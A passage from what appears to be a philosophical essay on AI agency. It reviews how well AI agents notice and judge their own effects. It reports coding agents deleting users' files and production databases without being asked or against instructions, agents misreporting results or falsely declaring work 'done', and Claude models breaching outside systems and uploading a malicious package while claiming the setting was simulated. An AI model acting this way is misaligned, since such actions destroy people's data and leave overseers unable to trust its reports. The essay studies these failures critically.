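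The multidimensional view therefore keeps one necessary condition, having a goal, and we still have to decide what counts as having one. Dung uses Dennett's test of whether assuming a goal helps us to predict or understand a system's behaviour. Dung concludes that a pocket calculator has no goals, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state, but that a sufficiently complex language model has the goal of predicting text accurately. It is hard to see what state a model that only predicts text maintains that a calculator doesn't.

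If we take the idea of maintaining a state seriously, the minimum includes some sensitivity to outcomes. A thermostat can't restore a room's temperature unless something in it responds to the cold. Such a response requires much less than learning from mistaken expectations, so a system could meet the minimum and still have learning marked "absent" in its profile.

### Is agency something people attribute?

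In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject all attempts to measure a machine's agency. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular situations, rather than a property an individual has more or less of. By attributing agency, people settle who may be praised, blamed or asked for reasons. Timaite and Castelle criticise Chan and colleagues for describing agency as something that can increase, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for relying uncritically on definitions from AI research.

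They worry that companies will shift blame onto their products by describing machines as increasingly agentic. To show how far current systems are from being accountable, they ask whether we would blame an AI agent for failing, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They favour licensing, and note that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate.

The autonomy row of the table supports part of their case. If an office requires someone to approve every command the coding agent runs, the agent becomes less autonomous even though its software stays the same. Its profile therefore partly describes how the office uses it.

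But other rows describe what the system does, regardless of what anyone attributes to it, such as whether the coding agent changes its plan after a failed test. Timaite and Castelle's own account of agency also includes "flexibility", which covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Researchers can test for these abilities in one machine or in people and machines working together. Chan and colleagues can also share the worry about blame, since they never claimed that a more agentic machine takes responsibility away from its makers.

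### Unity of purpose

A system could have all seven capacities and still make no progress toward its goals. Suppose the coding agent has to make a program both fast and easy to read. In the morning it rewrites a section to run faster, and in the afternoon it restores the old version because it was easier to read. Each edit achieves the agent's aim at the time, and the tests pass, but together the edits leave the program unchanged.

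Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that most accounts of AI agency overlook whether a system's goals fit together. Theorists who follow Dennett include some coherence automatically, because they attribute goals from patterns in behaviour, and behaviour that keeps undoing itself shows no such pattern. Realists look for goals inside the system, where a goal may exist whether or not it fits with the others. Shea therefore thinks they should add coherence as a further dimension of agency.

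In *Representation and Agency*, a short piece from April 2026, Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep the respect of friends. The person has to balance these goals in a fairly stable way, because someone who ate greedily one minute and sacrificed food for the friends' respect the next might achieve neither. Shea adds that a good deal of incoherence is normal in people, so coherence can't be an all-or-nothing test.

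The danger grows as systems become more sophisticated. A thermostat with one target temperature has no conflicting goals. The chess program balances many considerations, but it combines them into a single score, which keeps its choices fairly consistent. Sarma criticised the use of a single score in training language models, but this consistency is one of its advantages. A coding agent that receives several instructions in ordinary language may have no fixed way to weigh them against each other. It then needs another way to stay consistent, such as a record of which goal it put first and why. Checking whether the latest edit worked isn't enough, because every edit in the example worked.

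## What current AI systems detect and judge about their own effects

The coding agent that spent the afternoon undoing its morning's work checked each edit, but real agents sometimes skip that check, and some have destroyed their users' data as a result. Such an agent may have been unable to find out what it had done, or it may have been able to but failed to check. Only the first case would support the exclusion argument's premise that the machine cannot register and judge its effects.

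### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer, to rename a folder and reorganise some files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a command to create a new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. Its next commands overwrote all but one of the files.

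Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, which quotes a report by Ars Technica, explains how an agent can destroy files by trying to move them into a folder that doesn't exist. Windows instead renames each file with the folder's name. Suppose the agent tries to move a plan, a budget and some notes into a missing folder called "archive". The first command renames the plan "archive". The second gives the budget that name and overwrites the plan, and the third overwrites the budget with the notes.

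WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) reports Gupta's diagnosis that the agent never checked whether the folder had been created. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* notes that Gupta has since deleted his original post, so the details now come from other people's reports of it.

The dung beetle apparently can't notice that its ball is gone, but Gemini CLI could have listed the folder's contents after the first move. It found the mistake only when it later reviewed its commands, and wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." The assessment was fair but came too late to guide its actions.

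An agent can also overstate the damage it has done. A few days earlier, a coding agent made by the company Replit had deleted a database belonging to the businessman Jason Lemkin, despite his instructions not to change anything. It told him the data could not be restored, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked.

We need experiments to measure how often agents fail to check. We can't estimate this from stories like these, because people rarely post about cases where the agent didn't check but the folder did exist.

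### Half the data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and deliberately made a tool fail in one of nine ways. Every task had another route to the right answer. Across 2,100 runs, the agents' success rates ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Each agent gave a confident wrong answer in between 6% and 26% of its runs, without admitting that anything was missing. None of the four was among the strongest models available.

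The kind of fault mattered more than which model the agent used. When the computer refused access to a file, the agents gave a wrong answer in 15% of runs and reported the problem or gave no result in 78%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave a wrong answer in 38% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the true figure was $48,750.

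An agent can't correct an error if its only source of information gives it a plausible wrong reading, but these agents could have counted the rows or opened the file with a different tool. Kaynar and colleagues also tried having a stronger model watch each run, while simple code checked the final answer against what the tools had returned. If something looked wrong, the agent got a prompt to correct it. Correct answers rose from 46% to 56%, and confident wrong answers fell from 17% to 11%. The agents could therefore sometimes recover when prompted. Nearly two-thirds of the confident wrong answers remained, so failure to use other sources of information may not be the whole explanation.

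The agents' written reasoning affected what they did. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped them from reasoning step by step in words, the share of wrong answers rose by 8.3 percentage points.

A tool can also report a failure when the action succeeded. For example, if the connection drops just after a shop accepts an order, an agent that simply tries again will order twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) adds a small program that checks whether the intended result already exists before the agent retries. This made the agents more reliable without changing their models. The information needed to avoid the error was therefore available, but because the program did the checking, the result doesn't show that the models would have checked on their own.

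### What "done" is worth

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) provides a cleaner test of whether agents use the checks available to them. Four language models designed simple mechanical parts, such as washers and brackets, by writing code from a description, and software then measured each part exactly. The study counted a "silent failure" when an agent declared that it was done with a part that was valid but failed at least one requirement.

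| Condition (156 attempts each) | Parts that were correct | Correct when the agent said "done" | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 64% | 64% | 14% |
| Measurements supplied, but agent may say "done" before seeing them | 64% | 68% | 9% |
| Agent must see measurements of the final version first | 78% | 96% | 3% |
| A separate checker, run by the same model, decides | 62% | 96% | 3% |

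The measurements gave the parts' sizes, volumes and hole positions, but not the intended values. Agents that could finish without waiting for the measurements produced no more correct parts than agents that never received any. Once the rules made agents wait, their reports of being "done" were nearly always true. They could already compare a measurement with a description, but had not been in the habit of doing so before finishing.

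The difference between 9% and 3% might be chance, though the difference between 68% and 96% is far too large for that. Part of the comparison took place three months after the rest, which is another reason for caution. One bracket with an ambiguous description accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures in the main comparison. Without it, the silent-failure rate still fell from 11% with no measurements to about 1% when the agent had to see them.

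At their best, agents in this experiment checked their work and corrected it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 90% of its parts right in one attempt, and all 39 right when it had to check them, taking about two rounds per part.

An agent can notice an error without acting on it. DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make a sleeve with a hole 30 millimetres deep, and the measurements showed that the hole stopped at 15. The model's last message noted that the hole was half the required length, but still ended with "done" and a stated confidence of 60%. The agent registered the outcome and compared it with the standard, but this falls short of outcome evaluation as defined here because the comparison didn't change what it did.

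### Damage to something else

Checking afterwards is little help if the action can't be undone. On 24 April 2026 (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by erasing a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the company's live data and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had to fall back on a copy three months old.

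When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't verified this. That explanation may be right, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for an act whether or not the reason played any part in it. It seems clear that the agent could have read the storage company's documentation, or asked.

Other agents have been wrong about how far a command would reach:

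- In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds while rebuilding a test environment. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says that it mistook links for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the story comes from a Reddit post that has since been deleted.
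- In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, the model tried to make the name of the user's home folder refer to a temporary folder, slipped up, and deleted the home folder itself.
- Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Code, working from a file that described a live website, removed everything in the description, including a database with two and a half years of records. Amazon's support staff helped to restore the data within about a day.

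These agents had learned a good deal about what deleting things usually does, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues would lead us to expect of anything that succeeds at many long tasks. But they were wrong about some fact specific to the computer they were using, such as whether a folder was really a link. They could have checked, just as the doctor could have opened the patient's record.

A test that scores only whether an agent finished its task will miss harm like this. Suppose two agents each complete 90 tasks out of 100, but in the other ten, one stops with an error message and the other changes the wrong file. Their scores are the same, but most people would prefer the first agent. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) scores the two kinds of failure separately. The researchers define the correct effect of every action beforehand, then record whether the action succeeds, fails cleanly, or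 affects the wrong target without warning. A simple check that refuses doubtful actions reduced these silent errors to nearly zero, with a tradeoff that can be adjusted.

This still captures only some unintended harm. The agent that deleted PocketOS's storage volume may well have meant to delete that volume and been wrong about what was on it.

### Real effects taken for simulated ones

An agent can also predict an effect correctly and treat it as unreal. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a much longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but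 a configuration error had given them access to the real internet.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model then entered a real company's database. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was acting on a real system. Researchers showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled results as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address whether they were real in the rest.

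This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies whether the evidence looked real, and nobody asked the model during the incident. But Anthropic also replayed the incident up to various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model could recognise the evidence that they might, but did so less often as the incident went on. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers soon after it had settled on its plan, about 15% by its 250th action, and close to none by the time it published the package.

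Recognising the evidence didn't reliably change the model's behaviour either. In one experiment, researchers reran the moment before it committed to the plan, adding extra signs that the outside systems were real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the extra signs. Telling it plainly that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminding it which systems were within its task stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

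Yet Mythos 5 was closely monitoring the effects that mattered to its task, even as it discounted those that mattered to other people. It took more than a thousand actions to try to get the package published, and when one attempt failed, it detected the failure and tried something else. It would be very odd to say that nothing was guiding its behaviour.

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, though in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, so it could respond to such evidence,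 but it had hardly ever looked for it.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and calls Mythos 5's assessment of its situation both biased and negligent.

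In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. The test therefore can't show how they would behave if they believed this and were wrong.

### Forecasting one's own success

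An agent could avoid some errors if it could tell which tasks were beyond it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success on software tasks before, during and after the work. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Surprisingly, forecasts made beforehand tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

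*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) seems to contradict this. It tested eight models as embodied agents, which act through a body, and found that all eight judged their results more accurately after acting than before. They first predicted almost complete success, lowered their estimates as they worked, and generally still overestimated their results at the end.

Both findings may be right, because an agent's estimates of its success can become more accurate on average without getting better at separating successes from failures. Suppose an agent gives itself a 90% chance on each of ten tasks and completes five. If it then reviews its work and lowers every estimate to 60%, the estimates are closer to its actual success rate of 50%, but they are still the same for the tasks it failed as for the ones it completed.

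In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, agents told to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates. The instruction may have led them to find mistakes they were already able to detect, or it may have just made them more pessimistic about everything, which would improve an overconfident agent's calibration even if it noticed nothing new.

The mechanical parts give clearer evidence of insight. Without measurements, the models' average stated confidence was 97%, but only 64% of the parts were correct. Rodrigues and colleagues found that when the models had to see measurements first, the confidence of three of the four became a better guide to which parts were correct. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the chance that a correct part had a higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 72% to 98%. The fourth model, Qwen3.7-max, always stated 100% confidence. Its declarations of "done"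 still became more reliable, so its stated confidence can't explain the improvement.

Researchers can easily get a language model to estimate its chance of success at a task, but showing that the model uses the estimate is harder. An agent that expected to fail could ask for help or decline the task. If it states a 20% chance of success and proceeds as it would have at 90%, its forecast is useful only to whoever reads it.

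### Guessing and declining

A model can act on a judgement about itself by answering "I don't know". The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm calculates the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, while the other gives 2 wrong answers and declines 38 times. Their rates are 60% and 5%, despite equal accuracy. Some of the models with the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience have also had high rates, so greater capability evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to guess.

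It is less clear that the models differ in self-knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% without knowing anything about itself. Another might estimate its own uncertainty very well and still guess, as a sensible student does in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A high rate could therefore mean either that a model can't recognise what it doesn't know, or that it recognises this and answers anyway. We could learn more by raising the penalty for wrong answers, because a model that knew its own limits would withhold its least reliable answers first.

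### Detecting implanted concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tests whether a model can detect and report a change that researchers have made to its internal activity. The researchers record the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, add that pattern while the model is processing something unrelated, and ask the model whether it notices an unusual thought. To count as a success, the model has to report the change before it has written anything about the concept, since otherwise it could infer the answer from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings.

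Hahami, Jain and Sinha repeated the experiment later that year in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, using the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and also got about 20%. But the ability largely disappeared when they reworded the question or made it multiple choice. The model was better at judging how strong the implanted pattern was, with up to 70% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. It may therefore have detected that something was disturbing its activity without reliably identifying what it was. If so, the ability was unreliable, rather than reliable but never prompted.

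Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on whether a model can tell which outputs are its own. Researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When they also implanted the matching concept in its earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer apparently depended on that earlier activity as well as the text. But the model could be led to claim an act that wasn't its own, like the people who believed they had moved a cursor that someone else was moving.
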